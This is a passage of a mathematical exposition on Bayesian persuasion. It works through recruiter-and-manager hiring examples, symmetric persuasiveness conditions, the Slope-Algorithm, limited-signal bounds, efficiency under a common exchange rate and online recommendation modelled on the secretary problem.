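When candidates arrive one at a time, we also have to check that the hiring probabilities add up to 1. Hahn and colleagues argue that the sum cannot exceed 1, because the recruiter has no reason to say HIRE again after the manager has hired someone. It also cannot be less than 1, because they assume that no candidate has a negative value to the manager, so if he reached the last round without a HIRE, he would take the last person instead of leaving the post empty.

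This argument applies to rules of any form, including those that use long written reports, treat early arrivals differently from late ones, or involve many lotteries.

### A single test for symmetric problems

The optimality argument used only one of the manager's temptations, which was to ignore the advice completely. In general he has many more. When he hears "take the fourth file", he can switch to any of the other seven, and the same goes for every other message. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write these conditions as one inequality for each pair of options i and j:

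```
Σ p(θ) φ(i | θ) ρᵢ(θ)  ≥  Σ p(θ) φ(i | θ) ρⱼ(θ)
```

Here θ is one possible ordering of the files, p(θ) is its probability, and φ(i | θ) is the probability that the sender recommends file i in that ordering. The value of file i to the receiver in that ordering is ρᵢ(θ), and the sums run over all orderings. The left side measures what the receiver gets by taking file i when the sender recommends it, and the right side measures what he would get by taking file j instead.

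Eight files have 40,320 possible orderings, so the recruiter would have to choose 322,560 probabilities and satisfy 56 inequalities. Gradwohl and colleagues prove a lemma that replaces all 56 with one when both the instance and the rule are symmetric. Such a rule is persuasive if and only if following it gives the receiver at least μ on average.

A rule is symmetric if the position the sender names gives the receiver no information by itself. Under such a rule, she names every position equally often, and the odds on who is in each file, whether she recommends it or passes it over, don't depend on which position she names. Her coin toss is symmetric because the coin selects a person, and she then names the position of that person's file.

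The argument about ignoring the advice proves one direction of the lemma. The other follows from the averaging equation, where N is now the value of any file she does not name. If H is at least μ, every other file is worth at most μ, so he has no reason to switch.

Dughmi and Xu first derived the averaging equation for options whose values are independent draws from one distribution. Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019) proved the equivalence for all symmetric instances in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*. Gradwohl and colleagues extended it to a sender who can name only some of the options. If the recruiter could name only the first three files, H and N would have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the five files she could not name would be worth exactly 9 each, whatever she said.

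The lemma also covers problems in which the set of values varies. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, a financial adviser recommends one of two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be low, moderate or high, independently of the other. The investor cares only about short-term returns, which are 0, 1 + ε and 2 respectively, where ε is a small positive number. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others.

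The adviser recommends the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random. At least one stock is moderate in five cases out of nine, and the investor then gets 1 + ε. In the other four cases, the random pick averages 1. Following her recommendation is therefore worth 1 + 5ε/9 to him, which is more than the average stock's 1 + ε/3, so the rule is persuasive. The adviser's expected payoff is 5/9, compared with 1/3 if she reveals everything or nothing.

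### What goes wrong without symmetry

The lemma needs both the problem and the rule to be symmetric. If the manager could tell some of the files apart beforehand, one overall average would no longer be enough.

The rule can also break the symmetry. Suppose the recruiter recommends candidate 3 whenever that file is among the first four, and candidate 5 otherwise. Each comes up half the time, so a manager who always followed the recommendation would average 9.

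He wouldn't always follow, though, because the overall average combines two messages of different value. When she names the first file, it holds candidate 3 with probability 7/11 and candidate 5 with probability 4/11, so its expected value is 90/11, or about 8.18. The other seven files average 9.12, so he would take one of them. When she names the fifth file, he knows that it holds candidate 5 and is worth 12.

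She can repair the rule by privately numbering the files at random, applying the rule to her own numbers, and then naming the chosen file's actual position. The position no longer carries any information, and the rule is again a fair coin toss between candidates 3 and 5.

Dughmi and colleagues use the same device to prove that a sender loses nothing by considering only symmetric rules. Because the problem is symmetric, any optimal persuasive rule stays optimal and persuasive when the options are renumbered. If "take the fourth file" is good advice under every numbering, it is also good advice for a receiver who doesn't know which numbering the sender used. A random choice among the renumbered rules is therefore also optimal and persuasive, and it is symmetric.

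The last step assumes that the receiver maximises an expected value, as does the argument that a bare recommendation is enough. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) gives the exact condition for a bare recommendation to be enough when the receiver's choice depends only on his beliefs and his own type. The condition is that an action that is best for him under each of two beliefs must also be best under every weighted average of the two. A receiver who maximises expected value always meets this condition.

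Some receivers would act on either of two detailed messages but not on a single recommendation that combines them. Imagine a manager who would take the fourth file if he were sure it was an engineer's, or sure it was a salesman's, because he could plan for either. If the odds were even, he would leave the post empty. If a recruiter told him only to "take the fourth file", leaving the odds even, he would not follow the recommendation.

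### The shop with three products

The shop from the first section is a good test of the method because we can write out every probability. The customer's threshold is 1/3, since only one of the three products is worth anything to him.

With the customer's value on the horizontal axis, the points are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The frontier is the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the formula gives α = (1/3 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 2/3. The shop should therefore recommend its own favourite with probability 2/3 and the customer's favourite with probability 1/3.

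Suppose the shop recommends the product on the left. Bayes' rule gives the customer the following odds on what it is.

| Product on the left | Probability beforehand | Chance that the shop then recommends the left one | Probability after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's favourite | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Customer's favourite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Worthless to both | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The third column follows from the lottery. If the shop's favourite is on the left, the shop recommends the left product whenever the lottery selects its favourite, which happens two times in three. Overall, the shop recommends the left product 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 of the time, and dividing 2/9 and 1/9 by 1/3 gives the last column.

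If the customer follows the recommendation, he gets his favourite with probability 1/3. The other two positions share the remaining 2/3 equally, so switching to either of them also gives him a 1/3 chance.

The shop cannot gain by recommending its own favourite more often than this. If it recommended it with probability 3/4, following the recommendation would be worth 1/4 to the customer, while each of the other products would be worth 3/8, so he would switch. The shop would then get only 1/8.

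Gradwohl and colleagues give the probability for the shop's own favourite as 1/3, which is the correct probability for the customer's favourite, so they may have swapped the two. The error doesn't affect their lemma.

### When the receiver has a better alternative

A manager who can hire through an agency has another way to depart from the recommendation. Suppose the agency offers someone worth 13 to him, and the recruiter gets nothing if he accepts. Under a symmetric rule, H must be at least 9 to keep him from choosing another file and at least 13 to keep him from hiring through the agency, so the threshold for following her is the larger number, 13.

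On the plot, the vertical line moves right from 9 to 13, where it crosses the segment between candidates 5 and 7. The formula gives α = (13 − 14)/(12 − 14) = 1/2, so the recruiter tosses a fair coin to choose between them and gets ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7 on average. If she said nothing, he would go to the agency and she would get 0. Full honesty would still give her 2.

The advice now helps him tell the files apart. The file she names is worth 13 to him, and by the averaging equation the others are each worth (72 − 13)/7, or about 8.43. He still gains nothing overall, because he could have had 13 from the agency.

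An alternative worth less than 9 changes nothing, since picking a file blind is already better. If the recruiter has a stake in the alternative, this adds a point on the threshold line at the height of its value to her. If the agency paid her a commission worth 7.5, that point would be above the frontier's height of 7, so she would send him to the agency.

She could also pay him to follow her recommendation. Dughmi and colleagues study a sender who promises a payment that the receiver collects only if he takes the recommended option. This requires both people's values to be in the same currency, so suppose each point is worth £1,000 to either of them.

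Without the agency, the recruiter does better not to pay the manager. If she always recommended candidate 3, the other files would average 9.43, and she would have to pay 9.43 − 6 = 3.43 points to stop the manager from switching. That would leave her with 6.57, compared with 9 from the coin toss. The payment is larger than the 3 points by which candidate 3 falls short of the threshold, because recommending a poor candidate also makes the other files more attractive. She would pay 8/7 of a point for each missing point, or n/(n − 1) in general, whereas making it up with the lottery lowers her own expected total by 1/3 of a point. Dughmi and colleagues prove that in a symmetric problem where only the receiver can be paid, the sender's best rule is either the best one without payments or the one that recommends whichever option has the highest ξ + ρ × n/(n − 1).

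A strong outside option can make paying the manager worthwhile. If the agency's candidate were worth 15 to him, the recruiter's best lottery would mix candidates 7 and 8 and give her 4. If she instead always recommended candidate 5 and paid him 3 points, he would get 15 and she would keep 5. The payment now has to cover only the gap between candidate 5 and the agency's offer, so she gives up 1 point for each point he is short. With the lottery, she would give up 2 points at this threshold for each extra point he gets.

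## Using one exchange rate when the set of options varies

With the eight candidates, chance decides only the order of the files, and the sender and receiver both know which value pairs the files contain. Often the options themselves change, as when different people apply for each post or a shop's stock differs from week to week. The receiver then knows which sets of options can come up and how likely each one is, but only the sender sees which set has come up.

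Each set of options has its own frontier, so the sender has to choose a point on each. Treating each set as a separate problem with the same threshold usually leaves her worse off. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that the frontiers have the same slope at her best points, which means she trades her own value for the receiver's at the same exchange rate in every set.

### Two pairs of applicants

Suppose two people apply for each post. They are a steep pair or a shallow pair, depending on the slope of the line that joins them on the plot, and the two kinds are equally likely.

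| | Recruiter's favourite (ρ, ξ) | Manager's favourite (ρ, ξ) | Slope of the line | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep pair | (2, 10) | (8, 4) | −1 | 5 |
| Shallow pair | (2, 6) | (6, 5) | −1/4 | 4 |

The two files are in random order, and the manager doesn't know which pair he has. His threshold is 4.5, the average over the two pairs.

The recruiter could apply the fixed-set procedure to each pair, using 4.5 both times. With the steep pair, she would recommend the manager's favourite with probability 5/12, which is worth 7.5 to her. With the shallow pair, she would do so with probability 5/8, which is worth 5.375. Her average would be about 6.44.

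She can do better, because the manager only needs 4.5 on average over the two pairs. Giving him one more point lowers her value by 1 with the steep pair but by only 1/4 with the shallow pair, so she should give him as much as possible with the shallow pair. She does this by always recommending (6, 5) when that pair comes up, which gives him 6. He then needs only 3 from the steep pair, so she recommends (8, 4) with probability 1/6 and (2, 10) otherwise. Her value is 9 with the steep pair and 5 with the shallow one, which averages 7.

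We can check that 7 is the maximum by scoring each candidate as before, now at an exchange rate of 1, which gives ξ + ρ. Both candidates in the steep pair score 12, and those in the shallow pair score 8 and 11, so no rule can average more than (12 + 11)/2 = 11.5. The manager must average at least 4.5, so the recruiter can average at most 7.

### Why the slopes must agree

The proof starts from any persuasive rule and improves it in two steps. For each set, the rule gives the receiver and the sender average values, which are the coordinates of a point in that set's hull. The first step moves each point straight up to its set's frontier, as with a single set.

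The second step is an exchange between two sets. Say they come up with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and that their points lie on segments with slopes s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is the steeper. The sender moves the first point to the right by δq₂ and the second to the left by δq₁, where δ is a small positive number. The receiver's overall average changes by

```
q₁ × δq₂ − q₂ × δq₁ = 0
```

and the sender's changes by

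```
q₁ × δq₂ × s₁ − q₂ × δq₁ × s₂ = δ q₁ q₂ (s₁ − s₂) > 0
```

The last expression is positive because s₂ is the more negative slope. The sender can therefore keep gaining from exchanges until all sets have the same slope.

With the two pairs of applicants, she can start from the rule that gave the manager 4.5 each time. Raising his value to 6 with the shallow pair lowers hers by 0.375, while reducing his to 3 with the steep pair raises hers by 1.5. Her average value rises by half the difference, about 0.56, from 6.44 to 7.

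The exchange stops there because (6, 5) is the end of the shallow pair's frontier. Any straight edge steeper than −1/4, lowered onto that frontier from above, first touches it at (6, 5), including one with the steep pair's slope of −1. The theorem requires only that edges with one common slope touch every frontier at the sender's chosen points, any of which may be corners.

The sender turns these points into recommendations as before, using a separate lottery for each set of options. The rule is symmetric and gives the receiver at least his threshold on average, so it is persuasive.

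The common exchange rate also follows from a more general result. In their paper on duality, Dughmi and colleagues show that every persuasion problem has a list of prices λ(i, j), one for each of the receiver's temptations to take option j when the sender recommends i. Whatever the state, the best rule recommends an option with the highest

```
ξᵢ + Σ λ(i, j) × (ρᵢ − ρⱼ)
```

where the sum runs over the other options j. In a symmetric problem all the prices can equal a single λ. The score then becomes ξᵢ + nλρᵢ, minus λ times the total ρ of the set, which is the same for every option in the set and doesn't affect the choice. The exchange rate is therefore nλ. For the two pairs of applicants, λ is 1/2. The best score is 7 with either pair, which is also the recruiter's average.

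### What the receiver must not know

The recruiter's rule works only if the manager doesn't know which pair he is choosing from. If he learns that he has the steep pair, following the recommendation is worth 3 to him and the other file is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so he takes the other file. With the shallow pair, he follows the recommendation and gets 6. If he always knew the pair, he would average 6.5 instead of 4.5, and the recruiter would average 5 instead of 7.

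The recommendation doesn't reveal the pair, because the recruiter is equally likely to say "take the left file" with either pair. When the manager hears it, he thinks the left file is (6, 5) with probability 1/2, (2, 10) with probability 5/12 and (8, 4) with probability 1/12, which averages 4.5 for him. If the recruiter added a reason, such as "she is the better of two similar people", he might work out the pair and stop following her recommendation.

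If the manager always sees which pair it is, the recruiter has to meet each pair's average, 5 for the steep pair and 4 for the shallow one. She tosses a fair coin in both cases and gets 7 and 5.5, or 6.25 on average. Keeping the pair secret therefore raises her average by 0.75. In general she can't gain by disclosing the set, because a rule that meets the average of every set separately also meets the overall average.

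### The Slope-Algorithm

If there are only a few possible sets, the sender can find the best rule by listing the segments of all the frontiers and using those with the best exchange rate first, as in the multiple-choice knapsack problem, with one group of items for each set. The list is usually far too long for this. For example, if fifty files each hold one of ten value pairs, drawn independently, there are about 12.6 billion possible collections, each with its own frontier.

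The Slope-Algorithm of Gradwohl and colleagues avoids going through the sets. A type is a value pair that can occur, and the common slope must either equal the slope of a line between two types or lie between two such slopes. Ten types form 45 pairs, so there are at most 45 slopes and 46 gaps to try.

1. For every two types a and b, compute the slope of the line between them. Discard the pair if the slope is positive, because one type then dominates the other.
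2. Compute the probability that the segment from a to b lies on the frontier of the set that comes up. Keep its slope if the probability is above zero.
3. Sort these slopes. Add one slope from each gap between neighbours, one that is shallower than all of them and one that is steeper. All the slopes in a gap touch the same corners, so any one will do.
4. For each slope on the list, compute the probability that each type is the only point of the frontier that an edge with this slope touches.
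5. For each slope, solve a linear programme. Its unknowns are the mixing odds on the segments with exactly that slope, and its one constraint is that the receiver's average reaches the threshold.
6. Keep the slope and the odds that give the sender the most.

For the two pairs of applicants, step 2 leaves only the slopes −1/4 and −1. It excludes other lines, such as the one from (2, 10) to (6, 5), because they join people who never apply together. Step 3 adds three slopes, for example −1/8, −1/2 and −2, and in step 5 we consider the following.

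| Slope | Steep pair | Shallow pair | Manager's average | Recruiter's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/8 | (2, 10) | (2, 6) | 2 | 8 |
| −1/4 | (2, 10) | any mixture | 2 to 4 | 8 to 7.5 |
| −1/2 | (2, 10) | (6, 5) | 4 | 7.5 |
| −1 | any mixture | (6, 5) | 4 to 7 | 7.5 to 4.5 |
| −2 | (8, 4) | (6, 5) | 7 | 4.5 |

Only the last two slopes can reach the threshold of 4.5. The best point is one-sixth of the way along the row for −1, where the recruiter gets 7.

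The sender needs to remember very little of this. When she sees the files, she draws the frontier of that set and finds where a line with the chosen slope touches it. If the line touches one corner, she recommends that person. If it touches a whole segment, she randomises between the people at its two ends, using the odds from step 5. Because only one constraint links the linear programme's unknowns, she can always choose the odds so that she randomises for at most one pair of types.

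Most of the computation is calculating probabilities. With m types, the running time is at most proportional to the time needed for m³ probability calculations and m² linear programmes. This is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as long as each probability is quick to compute. Gradwohl and colleagues show how to compute the probabilities quickly in three cases.

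**Independent identical draws.** Every file is a separate draw from one distribution. Let q_a and q_b be the chances that a file holds type a or type b, and Q the chance that it holds a type on or below the line through them. If no third type lies on that line, the segment is on the frontier with probability

```
Qⁿ − (Q − q_a)ⁿ − (Q − q_b)ⁿ + (Q − q_a − q_b)ⁿ
```

because all n files must lie on or below the line and both types must be present. In the example with two stocks, the segment from a moderate stock to a high one has Q = 1 and q_a = q_b = 1/3, which gives 1 − 4/9 − 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. This is the chance of drawing one stock of each kind.

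One list of options is drawn at random from one or more possible lists, and its files are in random order. The recruiter's eight candidates form a single list, and the two pairs of applicants form two lists. When the sender can name every file, a segment's probability is the probability of its list, provided no candidate on the list lies above the segment.

In the **prophet-secretary** case, each file comes from a different distribution, and the files are then shuffled at random. For example, a shortlist might have one person from each of eight agencies, with the agencies' names removed. The sender multiplies the chances of drawing a and b from their distributions by the chance that none of the other distributions yields anyone above the line. This case includes the other two as long as there is only one list. The term comes from research on choosing among options that arrive one at a time.

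The two-stock example also shows what happens when the threshold does not bind. The adviser can recommend a moderate stock whenever there is one and still give the investor more than his threshold, so the exchange rate is zero. When neither stock is moderate, she is indifferent between them. If the frontier starts at whichever of her equally preferred options is better for the investor, she recommends a high stock over a low one in those cases. This does not change her own value, and it raises the investor's from 1 + 5ε/9, which he gets if she picks at random, to 11/9 + 5ε/9.

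### The auction method

Dughmi and Xu had already solved the case of independent identical draws using a different method. They describe a symmetric rule by the probability x_j that a given file holds type j and the sender recommends that file. The possible values of x_j are limited because she can only recommend a type that is present. To find the possible values, they treat each file as a bidder in a single-item auction, where recommending a file corresponds to selling the item to that bidder.

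Kim Border's theorem from auction theory describes which winning probabilities are possible. For any group of types, the chance that the winner belongs to the group cannot exceed the chance that at least one bidder does, and any symmetric probabilities within all these limits can be achieved. In the two-stock example, the chance of recommending a moderate stock can be at most 5/9, and the adviser's best rule reaches this limit.

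With m types there are 2^m − 1 groups, too many to write out as constraints when m is large. Dughmi and Xu therefore use the ellipsoid method, which solves a linear programme by repeatedly testing a candidate solution and looking for a constraint it breaks. They then convert the solution into an allocation rule for the auction, and that rule tells the sender which file to recommend.

This method requires the bidders' types to be independent. The two pairs of applicants violate this assumption, because a recruiter who sees (2, 10) in one file knows that the other holds (8, 4). The Slope-Algorithm handles such correlations and produces a rule that a sender can state with one number and one set of odds. Neither method extends to files that are independent but come from different distributions the receiver can tell apart. Border's theorem covers auctions with such bidders, but Dughmi and Xu prove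 that for persuasion, computing the sender's best value is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm.

Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler rule for identical draws. The sender solves a small linear programme without Border's limits, then marks each file HIGH or LOW by a separate random draw that depends only on that file. Each file has an overall probability of 1/n of being HIGH, and the receiver takes one of the HIGH files if there are any. When no value is negative, this gives the sender at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of her best value. With the two stocks, she can mark every moderate stock HIGH, half of the high ones, and none of the low ones. The investor then buys a moderate stock half the time, compared with 5/9 under the best rule. Two advisers who had each studied one stock could run this scheme without talking to each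 other.

### When the sender can name only some of the options

Suppose a form has room for only some of the files, so the recruiter can name only the first k of the n on the desk. The same theorem applies to those k files, and the manager's threshold stays the same. The set of candidates she can name now varies even if the eight candidates don't, because who is among the first k is random.

With the original eight candidates and a threshold of 9, using the cheapest segments over all possible sets of k gives the following.

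| Files she can name | Recruiter's best value | Guaranteed minimum (k/n × 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.35 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.14 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 8.59 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |

If she can't name anyone in particular, she gets 5.5. Being able to name just two files recovers more than half of the difference between 5.5 and 9.

Gradwohl and colleagues prove the guarantee in the last column using the Imitation Scheme. The sender privately runs her best rule for n signals. If it selects one of the first k files, she names that file, and otherwise she names one of the first k at random. The first case happens with probability k/n, so she keeps at least that share of her full value, provided that no option has a negative value for her. For the recruiter with four files, the scheme gives ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7, well above the guaranteed 4.5 but below her best 8.59.

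They also show that the guarantee cannot be improved for symmetric problems in general. Suppose one option is worth 1 to both people and the rest are worth nothing to either. With n signals, the sender can always point to the good option. With k signals, she can point to it only when it is among the first k, so she gets k/n on average. Limiting the number of signals hurts most when a single rare option carries all the value, and much less when several options are nearly as good as the best, as with the eight candidates.

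Without symmetry, losing signals can lower the sender's value more. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study senders who must use a fixed set of categories, such as a loan officer who has to fit every borrower into the bank's internal grades. They prove that if the sender's worst outcome is worth zero, removing one of k + 1 signals lowers her value by at most a share 2/(k + 1). The proof merges two signals into one. Averaged over all possible pairs, each signal survives intact in a share (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the cases, so some merger keeps at least that share of the value.

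Repeating the argument from n messages down to k shows that the sender gets at least a share k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For eight options and four messages, that is about 21 percent (12/56), compared with 50 percent in a symmetric problem. The bound on the value of a single message is exact for some problems and shrinks as k grows, so a third category can matter much more than a twentieth.

*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2016) shows that the effect of limiting the number of signals depends on the sender's objective. A mediator knows a buyer's valuation and sends one of M signals to a seller, who then sets a price. If the mediator wants to maximise the seller's revenue, M signals may recover only a share of order M/n of the revenue under full information, where n is the number of possible valuations. If the mediator wants to maximise the total gains from trade,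 a number of signals proportional to log n is enough to get within any fixed percentage of the maximum. For persuasion in general with a limited number of signals, the paper proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the sender's best value.

Symmetric problems avoid this difficulty because a single average determines whether a rule is persuasive. For files that are independent but not identical, Gradwohl and colleagues offer an approximation. If the sender's best rule gives the receiver at least his best prior expectation after every message, the approximation gives her at least 37.5 percent of her best value with two signals, and close to 63 percent with many.

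### Common weights and the limit on randomising

The common slope is also related to efficiency. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) studies when an outcome is ex ante efficient. An outcome is ex ante efficient if no other way of choosing options, whether or not anyone would follow it, raises one party's expected value without lowering another's. These expected values are calculated before anyone knows the state, which here is the set of options that comes up.

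The condition is that, with the same positive weights in every state, one for each party, any option the outcome uses must have the highest weighted sum of values in its state. If another option had a higher sum in some state, switching to it there would raise the overall weighted sum. Conversely, an outcome that meets this condition has the highest possible overall sum, so any change that helped one party would have to hurt another.

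With a recruiter and a manager, we can set her weight to 1 and call his λ. The condition then requires every recommended candidate to have the highest ξ + λρ in their set, with the same λ, the common exchange rate, for every set. The recruiter's best rule for the two pairs of applicants meets this condition with λ = 1, so it is efficient. The rule that gave the manager 4.5 from each pair does not meet it. Each of its points lies on the frontier of its own pair, but the steep pair requires λ = 1 and the shallow pair requires λ = 1/4.

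Arieli and colleagues use this to limit how much an efficient outcome can randomise. With P parties and S states, if we count the options that the outcome uses with positive probability in each state and add up these counts, the total is generically less than P + S. "Generically" means for all values except exact coincidences, which have probability zero if we draw the values at random from a continuous distribution.

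The proof works by counting equations. All the options used in a state must have the same weighted sum, so a state with u options in use gives u − 1 equations for the weights. Over all S states, the number of equations is the total number of options in use minus S. If the total number in use were P + S or more, there would be at least P equations for the P unknown weights, each requiring a weighted sum of value differences to equal zero. Except by coincidence, P such equations are independent, and their only solution sets every weight to zero. Zero weights are not allowed, so the outcome cannot be efficient.

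For two parties, the total number of options used can be at most S + 1. Every state uses at least one option, so at most one state can use a second. An efficient outcome therefore randomises in at most one state, and between only two options. You can also see this on the plot. Randomising over a segment fixes the exchange rate at that segment's slope, and a segment from another set would almost never have exactly the same slope. With two pairs, the limit is three options. The recruiter's best rule uses three, while the rule with 4.5 from each pair uses four, which exceeds the limit.

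In symmetric problems, segments from different states can have the same slope by design. Strictly speaking, the two orders in which a pair of files can lie are two states, and the recruiter randomises in both. Their segments have the same slope because they contain the same people. We should therefore count different orderings of the same set as one state before applying the limit. Independent, identically distributed draws cause a similar repetition, since the same two types can form the critical segment in many different sets.

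An outcome can stay within the limit and still be inefficient. Suppose the recruiter always recommended (8, 4) from the steep pair and tossed a fair coin over the shallow pair. She would randomise in only one state, and on average the manager would get 6 and she would get 4.75. But the coin toss is optimal only at λ = 1/4, and at that rate the best choice from the steep pair is (2, 10). She could give the manager the same 6 and get 5.5 herself by always recommending (6, 5) from the shallow pair and randomising over the steep one.

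Arieli and colleagues also treat the case of infinitely many states, each with probability zero. Generically, an efficient outcome then involves no randomising, except on a set of states with probability zero. Suppose the manager's favourite in the steep pair is worth 4 + u to the recruiter instead of 4, where u varies from post to post and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She no longer needs a lottery to recommend this person one time in six. She does it whenever u is above 5/6, when she loses least by it, and recommends (2, 10) the rest of the time. The manager still averages 4.5, and the recruiter gets about 7.08. She always recommends whoever has the highest ξ + λρ, with λ at about 0.86.

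## Recommending among options that arrive one at a time

A sender who sees every option before making a recommendation can run the procedure on the complete set, but many advisers see their options one at a time. For example, the recruiter interviews a candidate in the morning, the manager accepts or refuses by the evening, and any candidate he refuses takes a job elsewhere.

She loses nothing when candidates arrive one at a time if she knows all their value pairs beforehand, as with the eight candidates. Her loss comes from not knowing who is still to come, and its size depends on whether she knows the distributions the later candidates come from or nothing about them.

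### Unknown values in random order

Suppose first that the recruiter knows only that n people will come, in random order. She can then use the Growing Pareto mechanism, a rule proposed by Hahn and colleagues.

1. Say NOT to the first s candidates and write down their value pairs.
2. When a later candidate arrives, run the procedure on everyone seen so far, including this one. The threshold is the average ρ of these people. Draw one of them from the resulting lottery.
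3. If the draw selects the person in the room, say HIRE and stop. Otherwise say NOT.
4. If the last candidate arrives and nobody has had a HIRE, say HIRE.

If the manager refuses a HIRE, she says NOT to everyone after that.

Suppose the eight candidates come in the order 7, 2, 5, 1, 3, 8, 4, 6 and she watches the first four. Candidate 3 arrives fifth. The five people seen so far are worth 7.2 to the manager on average, so the best lottery picks candidate 3 with probability 0.8 and candidate 5 with probability 0.2. She says HIRE if the draw picks candidate 3 and NOT if it picks candidate 5, who has already gone. If she says NOT, the lottery in the next two rounds again mixes candidates 3 and 5, both now gone, so she says NOT twice more and the manager ends up with candidate 6.

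The recruiter now has to draw again in every round because each arrival changes the set, whereas with known values she tossed her coin only once. Step 4 ensures that someone is hired.

### The chance of a HIRE in each round

The chance that she says HIRE in round t doesn't depend on the values. For any given set of people who arrive in the first t rounds, the procedure selects one of them, and each is equally likely to have arrived last, so the draw selects the current candidate with probability 1/t.

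She must also have said NOT in every earlier round. The same reasoning applies to the set of t − 1 people before the current one, to the t − 2 before that, and so on back to round s + 1. The chance of getting this far without a HIRE is therefore

```
(t − 2)/(t − 1) × (t − 3)/(t − 2) × … × s/(s + 1) = s/(t − 1)
```

Multiplying by 1/t gives a chance of s/(t(t − 1)) for each round from s + 1 to n − 1. The last round has the remaining s/(n − 1). One line of the paper's lemma has s − 1 instead of s, but the chances would then add up to less than 1, and they must add up to 1 because the rule always recommends somebody.

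With eight candidates and s = 4, the chances are 1/5, 2/15 and 2/21 in rounds five to seven, and 4/7 in round eight.

### Why the manager still follows

Hahn and colleagues require this rule to be persuasive even for a manager who knows all n value pairs but not their order. Such a rule is also persuasive for a manager who knows less.

When he hears HIRE in round t, he learns nothing about which set of t people has arrived, because the chance of a HIRE is the same for every set. For each set, the lottery's expected value is at least the set's average. Those averages have mean μ, so the candidate's expected value to him is at least μ. If he refuses, the advice stops, and anyone he takes later is a random draw with expected value μ.

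The averaging argument from the fixed set also shows that, when he hears NOT, he does at least as well by waiting. Before the signal, the person in round t is worth μ on average. A HIRE would mean at least μ, so a NOT means at most μ, while waiting gives him at least μ. As before, he must not see the values of the people he has turned down.

### What the recruiter gets

For the eight candidates, we can work out her average by solving the problem for every subset that could have arrived.

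| Candidates she watches first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her expected value | 6.70 | 7.21 | 7.11 | 6.81 | 6.42 | 5.98 |

She would get 9 if she knew all the values in advance and 5.5 if she said nothing. Watching too few people leaves her with a poor set to mix from, while watching too many means she often reaches the last round, where the manager takes a random person. She cannot compute this table because she doesn't know the values, so she has to choose s using a guarantee that holds for any values.

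The guarantee compares her result with OPT, the best value she could get if she knew all the candidates. The main step of the proof measures how much she loses if one randomly chosen candidate is removed. The two people in her best lottery are called a and b.

With probability 2/n, a or b vanishes, and the proof counts the manager's value as zero. If another candidate with a below-average ρ vanishes, her threshold rises by (μ − ρ_i)/(n − 1). Beyond the threshold, the frontier falls no faster than a straight line from (μ, OPT) to (ρ_max, 0), so each unit of rise reduces her value by at most OPT/(ρ_max − μ). The total shortfall of the below-average candidates equals the total excess of the above-average ones, and no single excess is larger than ρ_max − μ, so the losses from below-average candidates sum to at most OPT. If an above-average candidate other than b vanishes, the threshold falls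 and she loses nothing.

Altogether she keeps on average at least a share 1 − 3/n of OPT. Repeating the step until only t random candidates are left gives

```
average value with t candidates ≥ t(t − 1)(t − 2) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)) × OPT
```

which is about (t/n)³ of OPT. The bound is loose for the eight candidates. If one of them vanishes at random, she can still get 8.84 on average, while the bound promises only 5.63.

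To finish, we multiply this value by the chance of a HIRE in round t and add up the rounds, counting the last one as zero. The factors t(t − 1) cancel. With s = cn and n large, the sum is

```
s/n³ × (n² − s²)/2 × OPT = (c − c³)/2 × OPT
```

The best choice is c = 1/√3, so she watches about 58 percent of the candidates and is guaranteed at least 1/(3√3), or about 19 percent, of OPT. For small n the guarantee is slightly lower. The paper's last displayed formula omits the factor of one half, although its theorem states the right number. Without that factor, the guarantee would be 38 percent, which is more than any rule can achieve.

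An ordinal sender has a better guarantee. Hahn and colleagues show that if she watches half the candidates, she gets at least 1/4 of her best chance of placing her favourite. She gets nothing if her favourite is lost, but losing the manager's favourite matters less because another candidate can usually make up the manager's shortfall. Each lost candidate therefore reduces her value by a share of about 2/n instead of 3/n, so the value after t rounds is about (t/n)². The sum becomes c − c², which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at c = 1/2.

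### Comparison with the classical secretary problem

In the classical secretary problem, one person both evaluates the candidates and decides. Hoefer's *Secretaries and Prophets* describes it as the sale of one item to bidders who arrive in random order with unknown values. When the number of candidates is large, the best rule is to reject the first 1/e of them, about 37 percent, and then accept the first one who is better than all the earlier ones. This rule selects the best candidate with probability about 1/e.

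The classical problem is the special case of the recommendation problem in which ρ and ξ are equal for every candidate. The recruiter and the manager then want the same person, and OPT is that person's value. No persuasive rule can guarantee more than 1/e of OPT, because such a rule would also beat the best rule for the classical problem.

In this special case, where interests agree, the Growing Pareto mechanism is the classical rule with a longer wait. The favourite among the people seen so far always meets the threshold, so after the wait she says HIRE exactly when the current candidate is the best yet. If she waits for a share c of the candidates, she finds the best one with probability c × ln(1/c). At c = 1/√3 this is about 32 percent, which is about 5 percentage points lower than under the classical rule.

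The longer wait protects against cases where they don't agree. A recruiter looking for one best person has seen that person by round t with probability t/n. A recruiter who needs a good mixture must have seen two particular people and also needs a set whose average is close to the true threshold, so the value available from the people seen so far grows more slowly at first.

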